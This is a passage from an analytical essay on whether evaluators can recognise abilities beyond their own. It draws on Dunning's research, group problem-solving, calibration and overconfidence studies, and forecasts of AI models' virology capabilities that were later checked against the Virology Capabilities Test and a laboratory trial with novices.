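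Dunning described the experiments in an interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. Participants took a test of logical reasoning, then estimated how many answers other students had got right on completed tests that ranged from very poor to perfect. Their estimates were accurate for students with about four right answers out of 20, but they guessed only 12 or 13 for students who had all 20 right. Dunning and his colleagues offered up to $50 for correct estimates, but accuracy did not improve. Participants agreed about who the worst performers were but disagreed about the best.

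On these figures, people recognise top performers much less reliably than poor ones. But the figures come from an interview that gives no sample sizes, and Dunning's *Vita* (2025) lists no article called "The Cassandra Quandary" among his publications from 2015 onwards. The evidence on this question is much thinner than on self-assessment.

Part of the statistical objection applies here too. Judges who are unsure about a test will guess near the middle, and nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so uncertainty alone would lead judges to underrate perfect tests. But it would also lead them to overrate poor tests, and Dunning's participants rated those about right.

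A simple way of marking would produce both of Dunning's numbers. Suppose that the test has 20 questions with five options each, and that a grader marks an answer as right whenever it matches their own. Let *g* be the share of questions that the grader can answer correctly, and let *n* be the number of right answers on the test they are marking. If people's mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, the grader's estimate is on average:

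*gn* + (1 − *g*)(20 − *n*)/4

The first term counts right answers that the grader recognises, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match the grader's mistakes. The average student in the 1999 logic study got 12.9 questions right, so *g* is about 0.65. A perfect test then receives 13 marks, the grader's own score. A test with four right answers receives 2.6 + 1.4, or exactly four marks.

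This fits Dunning's explanation to SmartPlanet that people reject right answers because they believe their own. Real graders are less rigid, since students usually know that some of their answers are guesses. Hard questions also lead many people to the same mistake, which graders would then mark as correct, raising the scores of poor tests. Still, the calculation shows that judges who are only average at the task could underrate the best performers, even without any special inability to recognize exceptional skill.

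The calculation also bears on premise 5, the claim that errors tend to be missed abilities. This grader accepts 65% of right answers and rejects 91% of wrong ones, so most of the errors are missed abilities. The test format explains this, because anyone who believes one option is right has to reject the other four, and will therefore reject most wrong answers even when that belief is mistaken.

Live Science also describes a simulated election by the sociologist Mato Nagel, in which candidates only slightly better than average always won. Nagel assumed that no voter could recognise leadership skill greater than their own. The simulation shows what would follow if the flawed-evaluator problem took its most extreme form, but is not further evidence that the problem exists.

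### Judges without an answer of their own

People often have to judge an essay, a procedure or a piece of advice, and they may have no competing answer to compare it with. When they have none, their errors seem to go in the opposite direction.

In a talk published as Patton and Dunning's *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), Dunning described an experiment in which two groups judged opposite versions of scientific statements. For example, one group judged whether pure alcohol contains more calories than fat, and the other judged the reverse. If people had no bias toward either answer, the shares answering "true" in the two groups would average 50%, but for most pairs the average was well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at spotting true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. A judge who lacks such knowledge will err mostly by accepting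 false claims.

Dunning also describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then joined an instructor to watch a video of the procedure. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors saw more than six. The students noticed 92% of the glove errors their instructors did, but only 15% of the swab errors. Someone who doesn't know how a swab can contaminate a wound won't see anything wrong with a careless procedure. Pride may also have made the students lenient, since they were judging themselves, but it would not explain why they caught most of the glove errors but few of the swab errors.

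People can also over-credit advisers. In *Tips From the Top*, 8,693 adults played a game after receiving advice from earlier players. The best players' advice was no more useful than anyone else's, but participants believed it had helped them more, although nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best players had given more advice, and participants apparently judged the advice by its quantity. In experiments described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people expected too much of advisers until the researchers told them accurately what to expect from each one.

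These results suggest that the direction of the error depends on what the judge already believes. People with a firm but mistaken answer reject better ones, while people with no answer accept whatever looks plausible. Someone with a shallow understanding of a subject may belong to the first group without knowing it. According to *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*, people who mistake superficial knowledge for deep knowledge are unlikely to believe that experts know anything they don't. Asking them to explain in detail how something works makes them aware of the gaps in their knowledge.

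### When one right answer persuades a group

Research on small groups provides the best evidence against a strict version of premise 2. If people could never recognise a solution that they had failed to find, a group member who solved a problem could persuade the others only through status or force of personality. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out four conditions under which a solution can be demonstrated:

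1. The group agrees on a conceptual system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic.
2. There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough about the system and the problem to recognise a correct solution when someone else proposes it.
4. Members who can solve the problem have enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

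The third condition matters most here because it separates the knowledge needed to recognise a solution from the knowledge needed to find one. In the card problem with A, 7, B and 4, for example, many people don't think of turning over the 4. But if someone who does explains that a vowel on the back would break the rule that vowels go with odd numbers, anyone who understands the rule can follow the explanation.

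Now suppose the group has to decide how many years in prison a burglar deserves. The members may all reason carefully, but they share no system that leads to a single number, so the first condition fails. A member with unusually good judgement cannot prove it to the rest. Psychologists call problems like the cards "intellective" and problems like the burglar's sentence "judgmental", and treat these as two ends of a scale.

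*Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998) gave a card problem of this kind to students working alone and to groups of five or six. It was solved by 9% of the students working alone and 75% of the groups. If 9% of people can solve a problem, about 40% of groups this size will contain at least one solver, so discussion must have helped some groups find a solution that no member would have found alone. Low scorers on such problems in the 1999 study could hardly tell which of their own answers were right before the lesson. An argument from another student may help in some of the same ways as a lesson.

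A short calculation shows how much demonstrability is worth. Suppose that each person has a 20% chance of solving a problem alone, and that groups have five members. If one solver is enough to convince the others, which psychologists call "truth wins", the chance that the group gets it right is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

If a solver needs the support of a second solver, the chance falls to 26%. If the members decide by majority vote, it is 6%. Laughlin and Ellis found that one correct member was generally enough on mathematical problems. Earlier experiments by Laughlin suggested that vocabulary questions usually take two, since a person who knows a rare word can't prove what it means without a dictionary. *The more the merrier?* states more generally that members who failed to solve a problem of low demonstrability may not recognise another member's correct solution. Dunning warns organisations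 against relying on the "wisdom of crowds" when too few people can identify the best idea.

*The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* summarises this research as showing that the strength of the argument predicts whether the majority changes its mind, and confidence does not. This suggests that groups don't just defer to their most confident member. However, Nate Meikle, who studies demonstrability in organisational teams, told Niccum (2022) that people at work may want to please their boss more than they want the right answer.

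Recognising a solution is also easier than recognising who is most likely to have one. Henry (1995), in *Improving Group Judgment Accuracy*, found that groups making numerical estimates could identify their most accurate member more often than chance. Beating chance is a low standard compared with "truth wins", where the group gets the answer right whenever any member does.

### Expert answers without reasons

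A demonstration requires the expert to give reasons. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, studied what happens when the expert gives only answers. At chess tournaments in Lebanon, 102 players evaluated positions from past games by choosing one of four numbers, each indicating which side was ahead and by how much. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own.

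One adviser had a rating of 2,335, higher than any player's, and answered 75% of the positions correctly. The other was a casual player with no rating, who answered 15% correctly, worse than random guessing. Some players knew which adviser's answers they were seeing. Others knew only that the answers were equally likely to come from either adviser. The table shows how often players who disagreed with the adviser adopted the adviser's answer.

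| | Knew it was the strong adviser | Did not know which adviser | Knew it was the weak adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker half of the players** | 39.2% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| **Stronger half of the players** | 42.5% | 15.3% | 9.5% |

Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that the players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know whose answers they were seeing, even though one adviser was right five times as often as the other and the players were not novices. Knowing the adviser's rating made a large difference, so players who could not assess the advice itself still used evidence about the adviser.

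The players made too little use of the strong adviser's answers. Even when they knew the adviser's rating, about half of those who disagreed with the adviser kept their own answers. Across both conditions, the advice raised the share of correct evaluations by 9.6 percentage points in both the weaker and the stronger half of the players. If they had followed the advice whenever it was more likely to be right than their own answer, the weaker half could have gained 30 points and the stronger half 22. Bouacida and colleagues attribute the loss to a strong preference for sticking with one's initial ideas, which other studies of advice have also found. The players therefore missed the adviser's ability partly because they could not see it in the answers and partly because they discounted it when the rating showed it.

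### How a novice can identify an expert

Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty since Plato. In the *Charmides* (170–171), Critias proposes that temperance is a knowledge of knowledge, which would let a temperate person tell people who know something from people who only think they do. Socrates objects with the example of a doctor and a quack. He argues that medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in its subject, health and disease, so an examiner must test whether a person's claims about health and disease are true and their treatments are right. Only someone who knows medicine can judge that, so only a doctor can tell a doctor from a quack, and knowledge of knowledge in general does not help.

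The weak step is the assumption that the examiner has to assess the doctor's statements and treatments directly. An examiner could instead count how many patients recover. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, develops this kind of reply for a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which anybody can. The novice cannot check the esoteric statements, but can draw on five kinds of evidence:

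- **The experts' arguments.** A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. But a quick and fluent reply may reflect debating skill, and people are already inclined to mistake the quantity of advice for its quality.
- **Agreement among other experts.** The more experts agree, the better, provided they have thought about the question for themselves.
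- **Appraisals by people who assess experts.** These include degrees and professional licences. Whoever awards them has to be able to recognise expertise, so the novice's problem returns one step further back.
- **Interests and biases.** A novice can find out who pays an expert without understanding the expert's field.
- **Track records.** These are probably the best evidence, according to Goldman, because some esoteric statements become exoteric with time. Only an astronomer can work out the date of a distant eclipse, but on that date anyone can look up.

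Agreement deserves a closer look because it is so easy to count. Dunning recommends it as well: "The best expert is plural", as he put it in an interview, Powell's *David Dunning*. Suppose that one expert has already endorsed a claim and a second then agrees. How much the second opinion adds depends on this ratio:

P(second agrees | first endorses, claim true) / P(second agrees | first endorses, claim false)

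If a second expert would agree with the first 80% of the time when a claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the second expert is a disciple who agrees with the first regardless of the facts, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. By Goldman's argument, a thousand such disciples add none either. A novice who counts how many experts agree therefore has to know something about how they reached their opinions.

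Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, argues that only some fields have what he calls a litmus test, which a person can apply without having the expertise. Someone who knows nothing about engines can still check whether a car starts after a mechanic has repaired it. Nguyen calls fields without such a test cognitive islands, and suggests that moral and aesthetic judgement may be among them. People have to rely on their own moral sense to find a good moral adviser, so those who most need the advice are the least able to choose the adviser.

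People with poor judgement in such a field can choose advisers who share their errors. The advisers then confirm those errors, and the people become more confident in their own judgement. Consulting several advisers does not solve the problem if the same poor judgement selects them all. A chess player in the Lebanese experiment at least had a rating to go by, which does not depend on what other players think of the moves.

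Fields therefore differ in what an outsider can observe:

| Field | What an outsider can use as a test |
|---|---|
| Short logic puzzles | A solver's demonstration |
| Chess play | Results against rated opponents |
| Car repair | Whether the car runs |
| Medicine | Recovery rates, if there are similar untreated patients to compare |
| Forecasts for the next century | Nothing until the date arrives, except the forecaster's record on nearer dates |
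| Literary criticism and moral judgement | Mostly the opinions of other people in the field |

Visible results are not always enough to judge someone's skill. In medicine, many patients recover without treatment, so a quack can have many satisfied patients. An outsider needs a comparison group, and setting one up takes knowledge of experiments, though not necessarily of medicine.

Outsiders have no good test of expertise in fields where success consists largely of other practitioners' approval, where results come too late to be useful, or where luck and outside causes hide the expert's contribution. They also can't judge an argument that is too long or technical for them to follow, unless some mechanical check can replace their judgement. Within a single profession, outsiders may be able to test some of the work but not all of it. A surgeon's death rate on a routine operation can serve as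 a test if the hospitals' patients are similar, but a patient with a condition that nobody has treated before can rely only on the surgeon's reputation and the views of other surgeons.

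## Whether people know when their judgements are unreliable

A patient who knows they cannot assess a surgeon can at least ask other surgeons. According to premise 3, evaluators who misjudge performance don't realise they need such help. Testing this means comparing people's confidence in their judgements with their accuracy.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated evaluator gives each of many abilities a 70% chance of being present, about 70% of them will be. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

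The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both. For *N* judgements, let *p* be the stated probability and let *y* be 1 if the thing turns out true and 0 if it does not. The score is the average squared difference between them:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect judge scores 0. People get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

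In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. First, group the judgements by stated probability. In a group of *n* judgements with stated probability *p*, let *o* be the share that turn out true, and let *ō* be the share that turn out true overall. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*p* − *o*)²
- resolution = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*o* − *ō*)²
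- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

"Reliability" is a confusing name because this part measures miscalibration, so a well-calibrated judge has a value of 0. Uncertainty depends only on the cases being judged.

Suppose four evaluators each consider the same ten possible abilities, and a model has four of them. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for each evaluator.

| Evaluator | Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
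|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every ability | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 40% for every ability | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 60% for five abilities, of which the model has three; 20% for the other five, of which it has one | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| D | 30% for the four abilities the model has; 10% for the six it lacks | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Evaluator B is perfectly calibrated but cannot say which four abilities the model has, so calibration alone is not enough to detect capabilities. But B knows the limits of their own judgement and has good reason to ask for help. Premise 3 describes someone more like an evaluator who is certain that the model has none of the abilities. That evaluator would score 0.40.

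Evaluator D gives every ability a below 50% chance of being present, and so would report all four as probably absent. But D's probabilities perfectly separate the abilities that are present from those that are absent. Anyone who knew from earlier cases that the abilities D rates at 30% are always present could classify all four correctly. C and D have almost the same Brier score, but only D's errors can be corrected this way.

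Researchers need many judgements to measure these things. If an evaluator gave each of the ten abilities a different probability, every group would contain one case, and the formula would give the highest possible resolution even if the evaluator had picked the numbers at random.

### The hard–easy effect

In a typical calibration experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely their answer was to be right, from 50% to 100%. Over many such questions, people were more confident than their accuracy justified. Later studies found that people tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

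Someone whose confidence hardly changes with difficulty will show this pattern. If they feel 75% sure of every answer, they will look 15 percentage points overconfident on questions they get right 60% of the time, and 15 points underconfident on questions they get right 90% of the time.

Psychologists have argued that the effect is partly an artefact. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in 1994 that random error in people's estimates of their own performance would produce it through regression to the mean. Critics of the Dunning–Kruger effect have made a similar argument.

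Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) blamed overconfidence on the choice of questions. Suppose people decide which of two cities is larger by picking the more familiar name, and this works for 80% of all pairs. A quiz writer who likes surprising pairs will include many exceptions, so people who are 80% sure, which fits the rule's general accuracy, may be right only 60% of the time on the quiz. Overconfidence shrinks when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar class. But a random draw also includes very easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate themselves, so the average can improve without people becoming better at telling when they are right.

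If the choice of questions explains some of the overconfidence, people judge their own reliability better than the early experiments suggested, but they are still overconfident on those questions. Evaluators of AI models often choose hard or unusual questions on purpose. Someone who has learned from ordinary use that a model's fluent answers are usually right may therefore be too confident when marking its answers to such questions.

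### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) argue in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that much of the research mixes up overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, and overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate, whether or not they are flattering. Premise 3 is mainly about overprecision. Questions like the one about absinthe cannot separate overprecision from overestimation, because a person who is too sure of an answer also overestimates their chance of being right.

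To measure all three, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, six easy, six medium and six hard. The students gave a probability for each possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more if their probabilities were accurate. The table shows their average errors after they had taken a quiz but before they learned any scores. The errors about the other participant are calculated from the published figures for overestimation and overplacement.

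| Quizzes | Average score | Error about own score | Error about the other participant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | −0.70 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | +2.15 |

On easy quizzes the students underrated themselves slightly and other people more, so they thought they had done better than others. On hard quizzes they overrated themselves and overrated other people more, so they thought they had done worse.

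Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity or modesty. Before a quiz, the students expected everyone to score about 5.4. Taking it told them a lot about their own score but less about anyone else's, so their estimates of others stayed closer to what they had expected. Suppose that someone expects a score of *m* and then learns that they scored *x*. Their best estimate of another person's score is:

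β*m* + (1 − β)*x*, where β = *v*ₗ / (*v*ₛ + *v*ₗ)

Here *v*ₛ is how much quizzes vary in difficulty and *v*ₗ is how much people vary on the same quiz. If the two are equal, β is 0.5. A person who expected 5 and scored 9 will then guess that someone else scored 7, and a person who expected 5 and scored 1 will guess 3. If everyone else found the quiz as easy or hard as they did, the first guess is too low and the second too high.

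By the same reasoning, evaluators who know little about a model will underrate it at tasks it does better than they expected and overrate it at tasks it does worse. Premise 5 covers only the underrating. The students guessed scores without seeing the other person's answers, so the experiment is better evidence about abilities an evaluator has not tested than about marking answers. A student's own score was also a reasonable guide to a fellow participant's, but an evaluator's own difficulty with a task may be a poor guide to how a model will do.

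Students were overprecise at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy calculated the range of scores that each student considered about 90% likely to contain the actual score, but it did so only 73% of the time. The figure was 55% before the quizzes, when the students knew least, and about 85% afterwards.

But the students had some sense of when they were misjudging themselves, and a weaker sense of when they were misjudging someone else. Those who gave wider ranges also made larger errors, with a correlation of 0.54 for their own scores and 0.23 for the other participant's. The second correlation is more relevant to evaluators, because they are judging someone else.

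After every quiz the students learned their own score, the other participant's score and how much their predictions had earned, but their errors about their own scores did not steadily shrink over the 18 quizzes. Moore and Healy had expected this, because people who already use scarce information sensibly have little room to improve. The students also could not tell beforehand whether the next quiz would be easy or hard, so their last result was a poor guide to it.

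### When experience makes judgement trustworthy

Feedback works better in some professions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied the successes of firefighters and other experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their views and found they mostly agreed on when an expert's intuition deserves trust.

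They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each candidate. He named this the "illusion of validity".

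People can fail to notice that their judgements are unreliable partly because confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even if the evidence is weak or repetitive. An evaluator who asks a model 20 versions of the same question and sees 20 failures may feel very sure that the model lacks the ability. But if all 20 versions contain the same awkward phrase and that phrase confused the model, the evaluator has in effect run only one test.

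People can also be confidently wrong when they have all the knowledge they need, so evaluators who know a subject well can still fail to notice their mistakes. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard made this kind of mistake, as did about 90% at some less selective universities. The students could all do the addition that would have revealed the error, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why they missed it.

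Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend looking at the conditions in which a person learned to judge. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience produces expertise only when people get immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task. Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under these conditions, and some could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the conditions, and in Philip Tetlock's research experts' forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

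The conditions differ greatly between weather forecasters and physicians. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns within a day whether the prediction was right. According to Kahneman and Klein, forecasters typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence and know that colleagues elsewhere understand the local weather better. Even so, they are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail.

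A physician's feedback is more mixed. Some treatments work or fail within hours, but a patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway or go to another doctor. In a 1992 review of expert performance, James Shanteau listed physicians among both the professions that judge well and those that judge badly, because they do some tasks well and others poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professions have it. It encourages overconfidence because neither the professionals nor observers can easily tell which tasks the professionals do well. But Kahneman and Klein's comparison of the professions rests on qualitative observations, and they give no calibration figures for forecasters or physicians.

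Feedback can also be quick, clear and misleading. In the early 20th century, one physician believed he could tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his predictions came true.

### Which results scientists can predict

Experts in a difficult field may still have a good sense of which questions they can answer. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SciPredict* while building a benchmark of 405 questions about the results of physics, biology and chemistry experiments, taken from papers published after March 2025. One question was how three copper catalysts would affect the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide at two temperatures.

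For comparison with AI models, the researchers recruited a separate group of experts, about three-quarters of whom had doctorates, and gave them questions in their fields. The experts answered only 20% of the questions correctly. For each question, they also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in their answer and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The table shows how often they were right at each rating when they answered without extra background information.

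| Rating | Feasible to predict: answers | Share right | Confident in own answer: answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 65 | 3% | 50 | 12% |
| 2 | 135 | 6% | 96 | 13% |
| 3 | 49 | 12% | 92 | 17% |
| 4 | 107 | 27% | 147 | 29% |
| 5 (highest) | 49 | 76% | 20 | 30% |

The experts' feasibility ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their confidence ratings did. With 20% of answers right, the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula is 0.161. Grouping the answers by feasibility gives a resolution of 0.051, or about 31% of the uncertainty, while grouping them by confidence gives 0.005, or about 3%. Sehwag and colleagues describe the experts as strongly calibrated, but these figures measure resolution rather than calibration, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability.

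These experts were much better at recognising which questions were answerable than when their own answers were right, which matters to anyone deciding when to call for help. If they had kept only the questions they rated 4 or 5 for feasibility and passed on the rest, they would have kept 156 questions and got 42% of them right. If they had used confidence instead, they would have kept 167 and got 29% right.

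Part of their success may have been easy to achieve. Some questions offered three or four options, while others asked for a number that only a measurement was likely to reveal. An expert who simply rated the numerical questions as less feasible would probably show some resolution without understanding any particular experiment.

The 15 AI models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and their accuracy hardly varied with their ratings of confidence or feasibility. An evaluator using one of these models to judge such questions could not have relied on its stated confidence to pick out the doubtful cases.

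The experts' feasibility ratings, however, also predicted which questions the models would get right. Experts who could not answer most of the questions still had useful knowledge about where a model would succeed. But the experts and the models were about equally accurate overall. A much more capable model might correctly predict results that the experts thought only an experiment could reveal. Evaluators who trusted the experts' ratings would expect the model to fail on those questions, and might not test it on them.

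### How much feedback evaluators of AI models get

Evaluators get good feedback on some of their judgements. Someone who thinks a model's program will work can run it, and someone who thinks its chess move is strong can play on against a good opponent. If they do this often, they can learn how far to trust their first impressions. But someone who marks essays or research proposals may wait years for a clear result, or never get one.

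Feedback on whether a model has an ability at all is more one-sided. If an evaluator credits a model with an ability it lacks, people will try to use it and find that it fails, but most people won't try an ability reported as absent. Suppose evaluator C reports that a model has the five abilities rated at 60% and lacks the five rated at 20%. Users try the first five and find that the model has three, which confirms that 60% was about right. They never try the other five, so C would get the same feedback whether the model had all of them or none.

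An evaluator who overestimates a model's dangerous abilities may never find out. If the evaluator reports that the model could help someone make a weapon, and the developer then blocks such requests, ordinary use will not show whether the report was right.

Developers also replace their models often, so a cue that was valid for one model may mislead evaluators about the next. In older models, for example, clumsy writing might have been a sign of weak reasoning, while a newer model might write equally well whether or not its reasoning is sound. By the time someone discovers that an evaluator missed an ability, the evaluator may be testing a different model.

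Some of these problems have practical remedies. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Evaluators could imagine that someone has found an ability they reported as absent, and list the ways their tests could have missed it.

Evaluators could also create their own feedback. Before testing, they would write down a probability for every ability on their list, including those they expect to be absent. A second team with more time and better tools would then retest a random sample of these abilities. The sample has to include some that the first team dismissed, since ordinary use provides little feedback on those. With enough cases, the results would show how well calibrated the evaluators are and whether they can tell which abilities are present. But the second team can miss abilities too,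 so evaluators who look well calibrated may still set their probabilities too low.

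## How well people predict what AI models can do

According to premise 5, evaluators mostly err by missing abilities. If this is right, people who predict what AI models can do before anyone measures it should usually underestimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two surveys of such predictions, both about biological skills that could help someone make a dangerous virus, that can be checked against later measurements. Most respondents underestimated the models in one survey and overestimated them in the other.

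### A written test of virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Each describes an experiment, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, built the test and describes the process in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight contributors, including virologists, wrote more than 500 questions from their own lab experience. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

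Virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, even though they answered only questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Each official answer reflects a consensus among several specialists, and one person rarely knows all of it, which helps explain the virologists' low scores. SecureBio thinks the models do well because their training text contains the views of many specialists.

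The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of whom had doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

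The survey also asked when AI would reach that level. The median respondent expected it after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and most experts thought the various capabilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with the virologists and found that it matched the top team as of April 2025, months after the survey. Both experts and generalists had predicted that this would take at least five years longer.

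This error runs in the direction that premise 5 predicts, but a forecast of a date combines two estimates: how good models are now, and how fast they are improving. If progress is steady, the time left is:

years left = (threshold − present score) / points gained per year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 40 points, the best model scores 30, and models gain 20 points a year. A model will reach the threshold in six months. Someone who thinks the best model scores 10 and that models gain 5 points a year will predict six years. If they learn the true score but still think models gain 5 points a year, they will predict two years.

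Experts have missed an ability only if they underestimated how well models score now. The Forecasting Research Institute says the experts underestimated "current" capabilities, but some may have correctly judged the models they knew and underestimated only the next few months of progress.

They may have underrated existing models too. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, already scored higher than the median virologist. Matching the best team is much harder, but a model that already beats the median virologist seems unlikely to need another six years to do it. Nobody had measured this at the time, and the people who built the VCT were also surprised. SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no.

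### A trial in the laboratory

The institute's other survey asked about a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and AI models and 76 with the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

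The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of their five tasks were core to the trial. These were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

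Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, or 5.2%. In the internet group five did, or 6.6%.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict these two percentages before the results were in. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table also includes the rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when deciding how many participants they needed.

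| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median virologist** | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| **Median superforecaster** | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| **Median of all 77 forecasters** | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Assumption of the trial's designers** | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| **Result** | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's predictions fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

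The trial had only nine successes, so its percentages are imprecise, but they are precise enough to reject the forecast for the AI group. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have succeeded. The trial does not rule out the forecasters' ratio of 2.3, because its 95% range for how much AI multiplied the chance of success runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

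Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Parry and colleagues say the trial showed that AI was less useful than forecasters expected. That is probably true, but the forecasters' clearest error was about how many novices would succeed at all.

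The virologists, whose forecasts were furthest from the results, are the clearest example of this. Their forecast for the internet group, which had no AI, was already 23 points too high. The ratio of their median forecasts suggests they expected AI to multiply success by only about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. Their main mistake seems to have been overestimating novices, perhaps because the work is easy for a virologist. Kruger and Dunning's best students made a similar mistake when they assumed their classmates had found the test as easy as they did.

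Seventeen virologists are too few to show that virologists in general forecast badly. Their median forecast for the AI group was twice that of the other respondents, but a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their respondents, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the samples. However, none of the 15 most accurate respondents were virologists, although chance alone would have put about three among them. Ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

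### Why the two forecasts erred in opposite directions

The models available to the AI group included o3, which matched the top team on the VCT. So the same model can appear to match expert virologists in one evaluation and to be of little use in another.

The VCT measures a model's answers to questions that experts wrote. In the trial, a novice had to work out what to ask, get a correct answer, recognise it as correct, and then carry it out by hand, many times over several weeks. Small weaknesses add up over such a long procedure. If a novice must complete ten steps in a row, each with a 76% chance of success, the chance of finishing is about 6.4%. If the chance for each step is 88%, it is about 28%. A forecaster who expects 88% when the true figure is 76% will therefore overestimate the final success rate by a factor of more than four.

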